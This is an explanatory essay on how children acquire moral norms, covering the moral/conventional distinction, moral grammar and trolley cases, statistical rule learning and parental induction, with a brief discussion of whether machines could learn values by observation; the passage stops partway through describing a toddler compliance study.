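# How people acquire moral norms, and whether machines could learn human values by observing them

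## What are moral norms, and by what routes do they come to guide behaviour?

Moral norms are standards of conduct that members of a group hold one another to and regard as binding because a breach would harm someone, treat someone unfairly or violate someone's rights. Rules against killing, stealing and breaking promises are the usual examples. Anthropologists have found norms of some kind in every culture they have studied, and children begin to follow them, and to correct people who break them, at about age three. Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether this behaviour comes from nature or upbringing, and psychologists, anthropologists and economists took up the question in the twentieth century. The question now also matters to engineers who build machines to act among people. They would like those machines to respect human standards, and one idea is to let the machines learn the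 standards by watching what people do.

### What counts as a norm

In general, a norm is a group's shared standard for what its members must, may and must not do, which they uphold by reacting to breaches. Norms cover much more than morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples ranging from the ban on theft to the rule about how close to stand to someone during a conversation.

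The reactions matter because much regular behaviour has nothing to do with norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, count an instruction as a norm only if enough people in a community follow it and also demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition because people expect others to queue too, whereas people who take milk in their coffee don't care whether anyone else does. The distinction is an old one in sociology. Williams and Gibbs, in *Norms*, describe a norm as a shared idea of desirable behaviour, not a statistical average of what people do.

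A sanction is any reward or punishment that other people attach to conduct, such as praise, a cold silence, a fine or exclusion from the group. Sanctions usually accompany norms, but Malle and colleagues leave them out of the definition of a norm because a community might never have needed them to maintain a particular norm. That seems right, since people can uphold a norm just by expecting others to comply and telling them so.

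A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, as distinct from the behaviour it helps to produce. Values such as fairness and dignity can bear on conduct almost anywhere, while norms are narrower. In preliminary research, Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene.

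A norm is *moral* when people treat it as binding for reasons such as harm, fairness or rights, and not merely because it is the local custom. The word is descriptive here, so a rule that a man must avenge an injury to his family may be a moral norm for people who see revenge as justice, even if it is a terrible rule. This definition is open to dispute. Philosophers spent decades after 1950 trying to say what sets moral judgments apart from other judgments but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, never came close to agreement.

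### Doing, approving and endorsing

What people do, what they approve of and what they would endorse on reflection can all differ. When a norm is in decline, for instance, people sometimes go on demanding it of one another after many of them have stopped following it. Theorists have tended to identify norms either with recurrent patterns of behaviour or with beliefs and expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* takes the view that such accounts only partly explain conformity.

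People may also approve of norms that they would reject on reflection. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) point out in *Moral Development* that societies that once accepted slavery and torture now prohibit both, a change that required people in those societies to change their minds. The standards a person would endorse on reflection are those she would still hold after learning the relevant facts, hearing the objections and noticing where her own views conflict. Nobody can observe these standards directly, because they depend on what she would think under conditions that may never arise. There may not always be a definite answer about what she would think.

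### The wallet

Suppose a woman finds a wallet at a tram stop. It holds some cash and an identity card with an address a few streets away. She walks there and returns the wallet to its owner. Why does she return it?

Perhaps she returns the wallet because her parents taught her to. When she was small, she came home with a toy that another child had left in the park, and her father walked her back and explained why it wasn't hers. Thirty years later, keeping the wallet doesn't occur to her. Or perhaps a neighbour saw her pick it up, there is a camera above the stop, and she is afraid of being caught if she keeps it. Or perhaps she looks at the photograph on the card, imagines the man searching his pockets, and feels for him.

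In the story about her parents, the woman has internalised the norm: she follows it for its own sake, even when nobody is watching. Philosophers and psychologists call this intrinsic motivation and contrast it with instrumental motivation, where a person complies in order to get or avoid something else. Instrumental compliance ends when the reward, punishment or expectation is removed, so the frightened woman keeps the wallet once the camera is off and the neighbour has moved away. Intrinsic motivation doesn't guarantee good behaviour, so one lapse doesn't prove that a person never held the norm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a diner is motivated by the norm of leaving a 20% tip but doesn't leave one because he wants the money.

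Sympathy is not instrumental either, but it is concern for the man rather than for the rule. If the woman had found an envelope of cash belonging to a large company, she might have felt none.

These explanations draw on three routes by which norms come to guide behaviour: teaching, sanctions, and motives that people have from birth. The three are mostly compatible, because they explain different things. Teaching, which broadly includes example and explanation as well as instruction, accounts for how a person learns what the norm is (for instance, that a found wallet goes back to its owner but a coin on the pavement probably doesn't have to). Sanctions help to explain why people follow the norm, including those who don't much like it. Inborn motives bear on why people care at all, whether about the owner or about what the neighbours think.

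In practice, a woman at a tram stop may well act for all of these reasons at once, and children acquire norms by a mix of these routes from the start. By their first birthday, infants help and hit other people increasingly often, and according to Dahl and Srinivasan, their families respond with strong signals of encouragement and disapproval. A mother's frown at a slap is both a sanction and a lesson, though presumably it works only if the child already cares how her mother feels.

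Psychologists of the constructivist school hold that children work out moral views from their own dealings with other people, rather than being born with them or copying them from their parents. Elliot Turiel, the American psychologist behind much of this work, described a child who watches one nursery-school pupil push another off a swing and hit him. The child connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, compares what happened with what would have happened without the blow, and concludes that people ought not to hit each other. But "it would be better if he were unhurt" does not entail "people ought not to hit", and Turiel never quite explained how the child gets from one to the other. Constructivists do, however, offer some explanation of why young people sometimes reject their elders' morality, which those who attribute morality to inheritance or upbringing have seldom tried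 to explain.

### Three senses of "innate"

A trait is innate if it develops reliably without learning. Researchers in this field apply the word to motives, to learning mechanisms and to the content of norms, which causes confusion because evidence that one of these is innate is not evidence that the others are.

Newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, and by their second birthday most children sometimes try to comfort a person in distress. These responses hint at an innate motive, perhaps an early form of the feeling that sends the woman to the owner's door. An innate learning mechanism would be a readiness to notice that the people nearby are following a rule and to work out which rule it is. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed an influential model of such a mechanism. Some theorists go further and suggest that people also have innate content, meaning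 a few actual norms, perhaps against incest or against harming someone on purpose.

In the wallet example, if only sympathy is innate, the woman starts life disposed to care about people in distress but with no idea about lost property. If she also has an innate mechanism for picking up norms, it would have worked just as well in a society that taught "finders keepers". She would be born with the rule itself only if the content of norms were innate, and it is hard to imagine anyone claiming that about a rule for lost wallets.

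Researchers who call the psychology of norms innate usually mean that its mechanisms are innate. Heyes (2022) observes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that they tend to leave open whether the content is innate too, because norms exist everywhere but differ enormously from place to place. Heyes doubts that even the mechanisms are innate. In her view, people inherit general-purpose learning abilities that many other species share, and culture builds the specialised mechanisms on top of these.

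### Hitting a child and wearing pyjamas to school

Children do not give all the norms they learn the same status. A child who hits another in the playground and a child who comes to school in pyjamas have both broken a rule. From the 1970s on, Turiel and his collaborators described incidents like these to children and asked the same questions about each: whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country, and why.

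Children typically answered that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said and wherever it happened, because it hurts. They thought breaches like the pyjama one were wrong only as long as the rule stood, and they justified the rule by pointing to what people expect or what the teacher wants. Turiel called norms of the first kind moral and norms of the second kind conventional. Most children distinguish the two by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. This contradicted Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading earlier figures in the field, who had thought that for small children "wrong" means little more than what adults forbid and punish.

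Researchers dispute how sharp the distinction is and whether it falls in the same place in every culture. Richard Shweder and colleagues asked Hindus living around an old temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and residents of a middle-class neighbourhood in Chicago to judge a range of incidents. In one, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with this, but the Indians judged it a serious breach, and their other answers implied that they considered it a moral one, although nobody seems to suffer from it. Turiel's side replied that the Indians did think somebody suffers, because they believed the meal would deprive the father's soul of salvation. If so, both groups condemn harm and disagree only about what causes it.

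Jonathan Haidt tried to block this reply by asking people outright whether an act hurt anyone. His cases were meant to shock. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. People in Recife, a poor city in the north of Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral breaches, and social class made a bigger difference than the city did. But Haidt had also changed the test by asking whether the culprit should be punished, which people may want for conventional breaches too, and by dropping the question about authority. Two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues stayed closer to Turiel's questions, and participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the cross-cultural question as open, which seems fair given how few clean studies there are.

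Americans can also believe in hidden harm. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that Americans thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own water before drinking it, even if the hosts allowed it. He concluded that disgust can produce the moral pattern without harm. When Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly, 71% of participants said it affected the other guests.

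There is trouble from the opposite direction too, with acts that plainly do harm. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, noticed that earlier researchers had used almost nothing but schoolyard offences such as hair-pulling, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They ran an online survey of 1,635 adults with rougher material. Each participant read two versions of one scenario and said whether the act was OK. In six of the scenarios the versions differed in whether an authority had forbidden the act:

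| Act | Called OK when not forbidden | Called OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse of trainees in a military exercise | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abuse of a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Hair-pulling | 14% | 4% |

The two columns clearly differ substantially, so harmful acts do not always produce the moral pattern. In another scenario, many participants thought it was acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004.

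Still, these results are weaker evidence against Turiel's view than they appear. A sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is also disobeying, which may explain some of the gap. Spanking and military training also have a purpose that some people think outweighs the pain, whereas Turiel's clearest cases had no competing purpose. In the hair-pulling and prisoner-abuse scenarios, about 85% of participants condemned the act even when nobody had forbidden it. Kelly and colleagues also found that the order of the two versions affected answers in most scenarios, and they could not explain why. The survey is good evidence that harm alone does not guarantee the moral pattern, but much weaker evidence that people don't distinguish moral rules from conventional ones.

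More recent work with children points the same way. Yazdi (2022), in *The Role of Culture in the Development of Prejudice and Moral Reasoning*, reports finding the distinction between morality and convention among children in Canada, India, Iran and Korea, using some examples tailored to each culture. Tailoring makes sense because wearing pyjamas to school may not matter in some cultures, but it also means that children could draw the line in different places and still be counted as making the distinction. Fairness also complicates this finding. *No Fair!*, a study of how children judge the sharing of rewards, found that 4-year-olds rated unfair shares about as serious as breaches of convention and clearly less serious than typical moral breaches. There is wide agreement on the plainest cases. Dahl and Srinivasan write that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but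 that they disagree about violence in defence of honour or on an authority's orders.

### The view from outside

In machine learning, a *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, and the learner tries to make the total over time as large as it can. The designer of a chess program might set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, and let the program learn which moves lead to a win.

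In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from such numbers by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and comes to favour the actions that have brought more reward, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones.

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their makers have trained further, partly by reinforcement learning, to give the kind of answers the makers want.

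An observer at the tram stop, whether a newcomer from abroad or a machine with a camera, would see a woman pick up a wallet and carry it to a door. Her actions would look the same whether she was thinking of her father, the neighbour or the man on the card. In the playground, the observer would see that children seldom hit each other and seldom come in pyjamas, but not that a teacher could cancel the rule against pyjamas and not the one against hitting. Malle and colleagues doubt that observation alone would let a robot estimate even how many people in a community follow a norm, and they would have it ask people as well. The values behind people's conduct are even harder to observe.

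## Do children learn morality the way they learn a language?

Some philosophers and psychologists think that children acquire morality much as they acquire their first language. A four-year-old can usually tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, even if she has never heard either before. She can do this although nobody has taught her grammar and she could not state its rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained this by proposing that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles common to all human languages, so they only have to work out which of the possible languages the people around them speak. If children acquire morality in the same way, they are born with a good deal of moral content, not just sympathy or an ability to learn rules.

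### From Rawls to universal moral grammar

The political philosopher John Rawls compared moral judgment to language in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Stich (2006), in *Is Morality an Elegant Machine or a Kludge?*, recounts how Rawls started from the fact that people can judge a potentially infinite variety of moral cases. Rawls thought that moral philosophy should begin by looking for principles that would yield the same judgments if someone applied them carefully to the facts. Similarly, a linguist looks for principles that accept and reject the same sentences as a native speaker. The speaker doesn't need to know these principles, and perhaps nobody could state the ones behind moral judgment either.

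Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer, John Mikhail and Marc Hauser took the idea much further than Rawls did. They proposed that people judge new cases quickly and without instruction because part of the system that produces the judgments is innate. Mikhail, a philosopher and law professor, worked out the most detailed version. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he gives two arguments for it. The first is that moral judgments have a structure that only a complex set of mental rules could produce. The second is that children could not have learned those rules from their experience. *Against the Linguistic Analogy* (Martin, 2012) points out that the second argument depends on the first, because there is no puzzle about how children acquire the rules unless adults have them. Mikhail claims only "modest support" from the evidence so far.

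Moral rules differ from place to place, as languages do. To explain the differences between languages, Chomsky proposed that universal grammar contains a number of switches, or parameters. For example, a language may put its prepositions before or after the noun, and what a child hears sets the switch. Her experience selects one of the patterns but doesn't have to teach her what the patterns are. Hauser made the same proposal for morality (and for music, mathematics and art) in *A universal grammar of [mental] life* (2006), a short piece for the website Edge. He suggested that people share a few abstract rules, and that learning narrows the possible systems to the one their culture uses.

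It is hard to say what the switches would be. The obvious candidate is a rule against harming people, with a setting for who is protected and when. Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, objects that there is no limit to the possible settings. Among the Ilongot of Luzon, in the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village. Other peoples have accepted harm as punishment, for beauty, for conquest and for fun. If a culture can add any exception, Prinz argues, the supposed universal rule is just "avoid harm except where harm is okay", and any verb could replace "harm".

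Moral codes may also have features in common because some rules are more likely to survive than others. Nichols, whose work Stich describes, looked at etiquette over the last 500 years and found that rules against disgusting behaviour were the most likely to survive. People remember such rules better because the behaviour already disgusts them. Nichols thinks rules against causing pain have lasted for a similar reason, since most people find suffering upsetting to watch. If he is right, similar rules could become common all over the world without anyone being born with them.

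None of this counts against the claim about structure, which doesn't require everyone to forbid the same acts. Mikhail's main evidence for that claim is how people judge hypothetical cases involving runaway trolleys.

### Four trolley cases

In each case, a trolley is about to kill five people. In *Bystander*, a man can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Footbridge*, he can stop it only by throwing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people say he may throw the switch but may not throw the man off the bridge, although each act would kill one person and save five.

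These two cases differ in many ways, and perhaps people just recoil from shoving someone off a bridge. Mikhail therefore also used two cases in which the man only throws a switch. In *Loop Track*, the side track loops back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if a heavy man standing on the loop did not stop it. In *Man-in-Front*, the track loops in the same way, but a heavy object on it will stop the trolley, and somebody happens to be standing in front of the object.

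Mikhail proposes that people are intuitive lawyers who apply two rules without knowing it. One forbids intentional battery, which in law means touching someone without consent. The other is the principle of double effect, an old doctrine in moral philosophy. It allows an act with a bad side effect if the act does enough good and there is no better option, but it forbids using the bad effect as a means to the good one.

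A person can apply these rules only after she has broken the story into the parts they refer to. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (Demont, 2013) describes the steps. The mind first finds descriptions of what happens (the man throws the switch, the trolley turns, the trolley hits someone). It then orders these events in time and works out which caused which. It labels deaths as bad effects and rescues as good ones. Since the story doesn't mention what the man intends, the mind presumes that he means well, and so treats the rescue as his goal and the death as a side effect. Finally, it checks whether he commits a legal wrong, such as battery, on the way to his goal.

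The check is to trace the chain of causes from the act to the rescue, and to count each effect as a means if it is on the chain or a side effect if it branches off.

| Case | Chain from the act to the rescue | Contact with the one man | Result of the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bystander* | Switch, trolley turns away, five live | Off the chain | Permissible |
| *Footbridge* | Throw, trolley hits man, trolley stops, five live | On the chain | Forbidden |
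| *Loop Track* | Switch, trolley hits man, trolley stops, five live | On the chain | Forbidden |
| *Man-in-Front* | Switch, trolley hits object, trolley stops, five live | Off the chain | Permissible |

You can check the table by imagining that the one man isn't there. The five still survive in *Bystander* and *Man-in-Front*, but they die in *Footbridge* and *Loop Track*. Strictly speaking, the means is the collision rather than the death, since the plan would have worked just as well if the man on the loop had somehow survived the impact.

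Two short rules separate cases that look almost identical, and most people who make the distinction could not explain it. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) drew on a very large web survey and data from patients with brain damage, and concluded that at least some moral judgments are universal and come from principles people can't consciously access. A web survey can't reach everybody, so "universal" is probably too strong. But Cushman (2014) describes the distinction between means and side effects as a well-established and consistent feature of moral judgment.

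According to Cushman, several rival theories try to explain what produces the pattern, and most treat it as an accidental by-product of mental processes that serve other purposes. So rules that reproduce people's judgments may not be the rules people use to make them.

Martin objects that Mikhail's rules do not even reproduce people's moral judgments. Men and women answer some moral dilemmas differently, and people favor the young, their relatives and members of their own group, but nothing in the table depends on who is standing on the track. A defender can reply with a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is what she actually says and can include mistakes when she is tired or distracted. Partiality to a cousin might be a performance error, like a slip of the tongue. But plenty of people believe that they *ought* to put their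 family first, and a theorist who attributes their answers to performance needs a reason independent of the theory. Demont presses this point, arguing that the psychologists who decide which judgments reflect competence are also building the theory of it, so they risk counting only the data that fit.

Demont also asks where the concept of battery comes from. Mikhail defines battery as contact without a person's "express, implied or hypothetical consent", and it is hard to imagine how anyone would show that a small child is born with that idea. If the child picks up the concept from other people, an important part of the moral grammar is learned.

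### The poverty of the moral stimulus

The case for innateness therefore depends on the claim that children could not have learned all this. Chomsky's best-known example for language concerns questions. English speakers turn "The man who is tall is here" into "Is the man who is tall here?" A child might easily guess that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front, which would produce "Is the man who tall is here?" Chomsky held that children never make this mistake, although they hear very few sentences that would correct it.

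The *Appendix* to a recent lecture course on moral psychology lays out the general form of the argument, following the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz. Applied to morality, it goes like this:

1. Children acquire a certain piece of moral knowledge.
2. To learn it from experience alone, they would need evidence of a particular kind.
3. They do not get that evidence.
4. So they do not learn it from experience alone.
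5. Children acquire everything they know either from experience alone or with the help of innate preparation.
6. So they acquire this piece of moral knowledge with the help of innate preparation.

The argument's logic is fine, but good examples are scarce. In 2002, Pullum and Scholz could not find one for language that held up. The *Appendix* lists just one since then, a 2003 experiment on what 18-month-olds know about syntax. Moral nativists, who think that part of morality is innate, have thus borrowed an argument that had little support even in linguistics.

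For the moral knowledge in premise 1, Dwyer chose the distinction between moral rules, such as the one against hitting, and conventional rules, such as the one against wearing pyjamas to school. As Prinz reports her argument, children grasp this distinction very early, even though parents don't explain it, punish breaches of both kinds of rule, and bring up their children in very different ways.

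Sripada had criticised moral nativism, and Mikhail thought the criticism assumed that children only have to learn simple commands such as "share your toys". In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), Mikhail replied that even young children have something closer to a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, tort, contract and agency, and that no known process of teaching or imitation could have given it to them. If children do know all this, it is hard to see who taught them. But "theory of tort" is a psychologist's description of a child's judgments. The child only judges that the boy who broke the toy should fix it, and the two sides disagree about whether a theory lies behind that judgment.

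Prinz's main target is premise 3. He cites research showing that parents do respond differently to the two kinds of breach, tending to meet moral breaches by asserting their power and appealing to rights, and conventional ones by reasoning about social order. Researchers have observed this among parents of three-year-olds, and there is similar evidence from Japan and India. Prinz also observed four toddlers of about 18 months at a party. When one of them hurt another, the parents got angry, sent the offender to sit in the corner and demanded an apology, but they never got angry about bad manners. Prinz calls this observation casual, and the sample is small. Children also learn the difference from other children, who will laugh at a boy for wearing pyjamas to school but treat him worse for starting fights.

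Children can also learn from how much people agree. In several experiments by Ayars and Nichols, reported in *Rational learners and metaethics*, people used the degree of consensus about a moral claim to infer whether it was true everywhere or only relative to a group. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month and may think this is true everywhere until she notices that people in films talk about July as summer. Similarly, a child who hears different views about marrying cousins but none in favour of stealing has some evidence that only the rule against stealing holds everywhere.

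Dwyer could answer that feedback about a child's own misdeeds covers too few cases. A child may learn from experience not to bully, but not that she mustn't become an axe murderer or an embezzler. Prinz replies that adults tell children not to hurt people, and that this rule covers many new cases, including axe murder. It isn't obvious that small children have any view about embezzlement. Prinz predicts that children will do badly where no such rule is available, for instance with norms about rank or sex. Testing this prediction would be useful, but he reports no results.

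The cleanest test would be to study a child with no moral upbringing, but raising one would be monstrous. The closest case Prinz finds is Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a forest in southern France in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. His tutor, the physician Jean Itard, tested whether he had a sense of justice by punishing him after he had done his lessons well. Itard threw Victor's books about the room and dragged him towards a dark closet that had served as a punishment cell. Victor had always submitted when he deserved punishment, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted and took this as proof. Prinz is unconvinced, because Itard had long punished the boy for stealing and may have taught him that sense of justice. The bite may not show a sense of justice at all, since even a rat can turn violent when punishment suddenly replaces an expected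 reward.

Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, agrees with the nativists on more points than Prinz does. In *Moral Nativism*, he accepts that the capacity to handle norms develops reliably in children and is probably an adaptation. But he thinks it develops reliably because adults organise the environment in which children learn. If a parent makes two toddlers take turns with a single toy truck, for instance, the toddlers get a lesson in fairness even though nobody has stated the principle. Children in many households will have had some version of that lesson by the time a psychologist tests them.

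Sterelny's view also shows that the argument's conclusion establishes little on its own. Everyone agrees that children are born prepared to learn in *some* way, if only with a good memory and an interest in other people. The nativist needs to show that they are born prepared for morality in particular, and "innate preparation" in premise 5 is too vague to establish that. (Heyes, for one, would attribute the preparation to general-purpose learning abilities.) Similarly, Hauser and colleagues may be right to conclude that nobody could have learned the principles behind trolley judgments from explicit teaching, but people learn a lot without it.

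Prinz ends with a challenge to name one inference that children make even though they receive too little instruction to support it. Mikhail's distinction between means and side effects is the best candidate, since parents do not explain double effect to their children. But premise 2 does not specify how much evidence such an inference would take, which depends on how well children use the evidence they have.

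### Learning from the corrections that never come

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that children could learn these distinctions from little evidence by ordinary statistical reasoning. Their idea rests on the *size principle*, which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. May illustrates it with a game over the telephone. A friend has dice with 6 to 10 sides, picks one at random, rolls it twelve times, and never gets a number above 5. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but it would be quite a coincidence if she were rolling the 10-sided one.

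The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose that a child is considering two versions of a rule. The narrow version forbids 4 types of act, and the broad version forbids 12 types, including those 4. She sees adults object to 5 breaches, and all 5 belong to the 4 types that both versions forbid. If each breach is a random draw from everything that the rule forbids, the narrow rule gives each particular type a probability of 1/4, and the broad rule gives it 1/12. The probability of the whole series is (1/4)⁵ under the narrow rule and (1/12)⁵ under the broad one. The ratio between them is

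(12/4)⁵ = 3⁵ = 243.

The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 243 to 1, although it is consistent with both. The child multiplies this ratio by her starting odds to get her final odds, so if she had thought the broad rule 243 times more likely beforehand, she would now be undecided. A single clear breach from the other 8 types would rule out the narrow rule.

Moral distinctions often have this nested form. The things a person brings about are a subset of the things she brings about or allows, and the harms someone intends are a subset of the harms he foresees. In May's example, a pupil might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will make her cry. According to May, ordinary experience and a collection of recorded conversations with children suggest that adults mostly tell children what they should or shouldn't do, and seldom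 blame them for what they let happen. By the size principle, the child should then conclude that the rule covers only what people do. She can work this out without being told and without being aware that she has.

Nichols and colleagues tested whether people learn this way. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about their paper, describes the experiments. Participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule, then judged whether new cases broke it too. When every example showed someone whose action caused a bad outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions with other bad outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent a bad outcome.

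The size principle predicts this, but participants needed less evidence than it implies. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example of someone causing the outcome on purpose was enough for participants to infer a rule about actions. In the calculation above, one example would give odds of only 3 to 1. Participants evidently expected rules to be about actions before they saw any evidence, and a nativist can say that this expectation is innate.

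Ayars and Nichols offer a different explanation. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found a single colour in each will guess the colour of a whole new bag from one marble. She has formed what they, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, call an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what bags are like in general. People who have learned hundreds of rules, most of them about actions, may similarly expect the next rule to be about actions. This is plausible, but testing participants who already know hundreds of rules can't show whether the expectation was there at birth. Small children would make better subjects, particularly if some had grown up with many rules about what one must not allow.

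The calculation also assumes that the examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids, and childhood may not provide one. Adults comment on whatever the child happens to do. If she has never been in a position to let a baby roll off a bed, the fact that nobody has scolded her for it is not evidence that the rule allows it. The lack of scolding would be evidence only if she had stood by while things went wrong and the adults who saw her did not mind.

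May also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or careless side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can reply that people learn broader rules for these because they get broader evidence. But parents scold children for careless harm all the time, and each scolding is evidence against the narrow rule that the size principle was supposed to favour. To explain trolley judgments, Nichols would have to show that children keep the rule about carelessness separate from the rule about hurting people on purpose.

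The biggest gap is that the size principle explains how a child chooses between candidate rules but not where those rules come from. A child can compare "don't hurt people on purpose" with "don't do anything that will hurt people" only if she already sees actions as having purposes and side effects. She also has to ignore even narrower rules. "Don't hit Anna on a Tuesday" may fit everything she has seen, and by size alone she should prefer it. Something has to stop her from taking such rules seriously, and a nativist could say it is the moral grammar. However, people need to tell purposes from side effects to understand any behaviour, such as cooking or catching a bus, so the ability is poor evidence for a mechanism that deals only with morality. On balance, Nichols and colleagues have shown how children could learn moral distinctions statistically, though not that they do, and this greatly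 weakens the argument from poverty.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Even if no moral grammar is innate, learning morality resembles learning a language in some ways. Children pick up much of morality without deliberate teaching. They easily make distinctions that they struggle to explain, and they learn their own community's version of morality, as they learn its accent.

But grammar is a single system whose parts fit together, and there is little sign that morality is. Nobody has found a moral counterpart of grammatical units such as the noun phrase. Stich suspects that morality is closer to a kludge, a clumsy assembly of parts made for other purposes. He cites work by Nichols in which people's intuitions about free choice and responsibility contradicted one another, apparently because different mental processes had produced them.

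People also argue about morals. They give reasons, demand them from others and sometimes change their minds. Sterelny objects that nativists who think of morality as a separate mental module can't plausibly explain what this explicit judging is for. People argue about grammar too, but their arguments about split infinitives haven't changed how the language is used. By contrast, May describes how Americans' attitudes to gay people changed within a few decades across a wide range of ages, ethnic groups and religious denominations, so the change can't have come only from younger people replacing older ones. May thinks many people found out that a daughter or a friend was gay, noticed that they could not both love her and condemn everyone like her, and gave up the condemnation.

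Such changes are hard to explain if children have a fixed moral grammar, as the nativists hold, or if they learn what is wrong from what their elders object to, as Nichols holds. Once enough people have changed their minds, others can follow their example, but the first had none to follow. May suspects that they changed their minds through ordinary reasoning.

Moral rules also differ from grammatical ones in that people are often tempted to break them. An English speaker who knows where a preposition goes puts it there, but a person who finds a wallet may know she should return it and still want the cash. Nichols, in *Rational Rules*, argues that people are built to follow rules in general, so that in the basic case, having a rule in mind brings some motivation to obey it. That may be true, but two people can know the same rule about wallets and still differ in whether they keep the money.

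## How do teaching, explanation and example make a norm a child's own?

Parents who teach a child a rule also want her to follow it when they aren't around, as the father in the wallet story presumably did. According to the American psychologist Martin Hoffman, the hallmark of internalisation is that, even when no one is watching, a person avoids the harmful act or at least feels guilty and tries to put things right.

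### From a victim's tears to a child's guilt

Hoffman paid special attention to what he called discipline encounters, in which parents try to change a child's behaviour against the child's will. In *Empathy and Moral Development*, he reports that the average encounter in his study of preschoolers took two or three attempts, though one took 17, and that the children complied more than 80% of the time. But he was more interested in what a child is thinking about while she complies.

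He contrasted two methods. *Power assertion* means using the parent's greater strength or control, for example by threatening, shouting, taking away a treat or smacking. *Induction* means explaining to the child how her behaviour affects someone else.

Suppose a boy grabs a girl's bucket in a sandpit and she starts to cry. His father stops him, firmly enough to get his attention, and tells him that she is crying because he took her bucket. If the boy looks at her, he will probably feel some of her distress. In Hoffman's theory, this feeling turns into guilt because his father has told him that he caused her distress. The father suggests giving the bucket back, and the boy feels better when the girl stops crying. After many such episodes he associates grabbing with guilt and feels a twinge of it before he grabs anything. By then he has forgotten who explained it to him, so the thought that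 grabbing hurts people seems to be his own.

If the father shouts and threatens to take him home, the boy thinks about his father instead. He may be frightened or angry, and he learns that grabbing is risky when his father is watching. Hoffman thought parents needed to apply some pressure, because a child who feels none may ignore the explanation. But a child under too much pressure can't take the explanation in.

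Colasante (2019), in *Aware and Tuned to Care*, found that children who were better at recognising distress, and who felt more sympathy, expected to feel guiltier after harming someone. Hoffman's theory predicts this, and Colasante notes that there had been little direct evidence for it. The finding is only a correlation, and a child who expects to feel guilty may not feel guilty after actually harming someone.

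Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, argued that more than the parent's technique matters. The child first has to perceive the parent's message accurately, and then she accepts or rejects it. The boy in the sandpit might miss the message because he thinks his father is cross about the sand on his clothes. Or he might understand it and reject it because the girl had taken the bucket from him first. This helps explain why the same sentence works on one child and not on her brother. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since a researcher who hasn't measured both steps can always blame one of them when an explanation fails.

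Earlier theorists gave parents a smaller part. Piaget watched boys play marbles and concluded in 1932 that children learn mainly from one another that rules are agreements. From the 1950s, Kohlberg asked boys about dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and sorted their reasons into six stages. Both men thought that obeying adults had nothing to do with internalising norms, according to *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001). *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) recounts how their influence also led researchers to focus on older children and their reasoning. Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, instead observed how toddlers behaved.

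### Alone with the forbidden toys

Kochanska and colleagues invited 108 children and their mothers to a laboratory that looked like a living room when the children were 14, 22, 33 and 45 months old. By the last visit, 101 children were still taking part. Each mother told her child not to touch some very attractive toys on a low shelf. In another room, she asked the child to tidy up a large heap of other toys. The researchers chose these two tasks because refraining from something pleasant might be a different skill from keeping at something dull.

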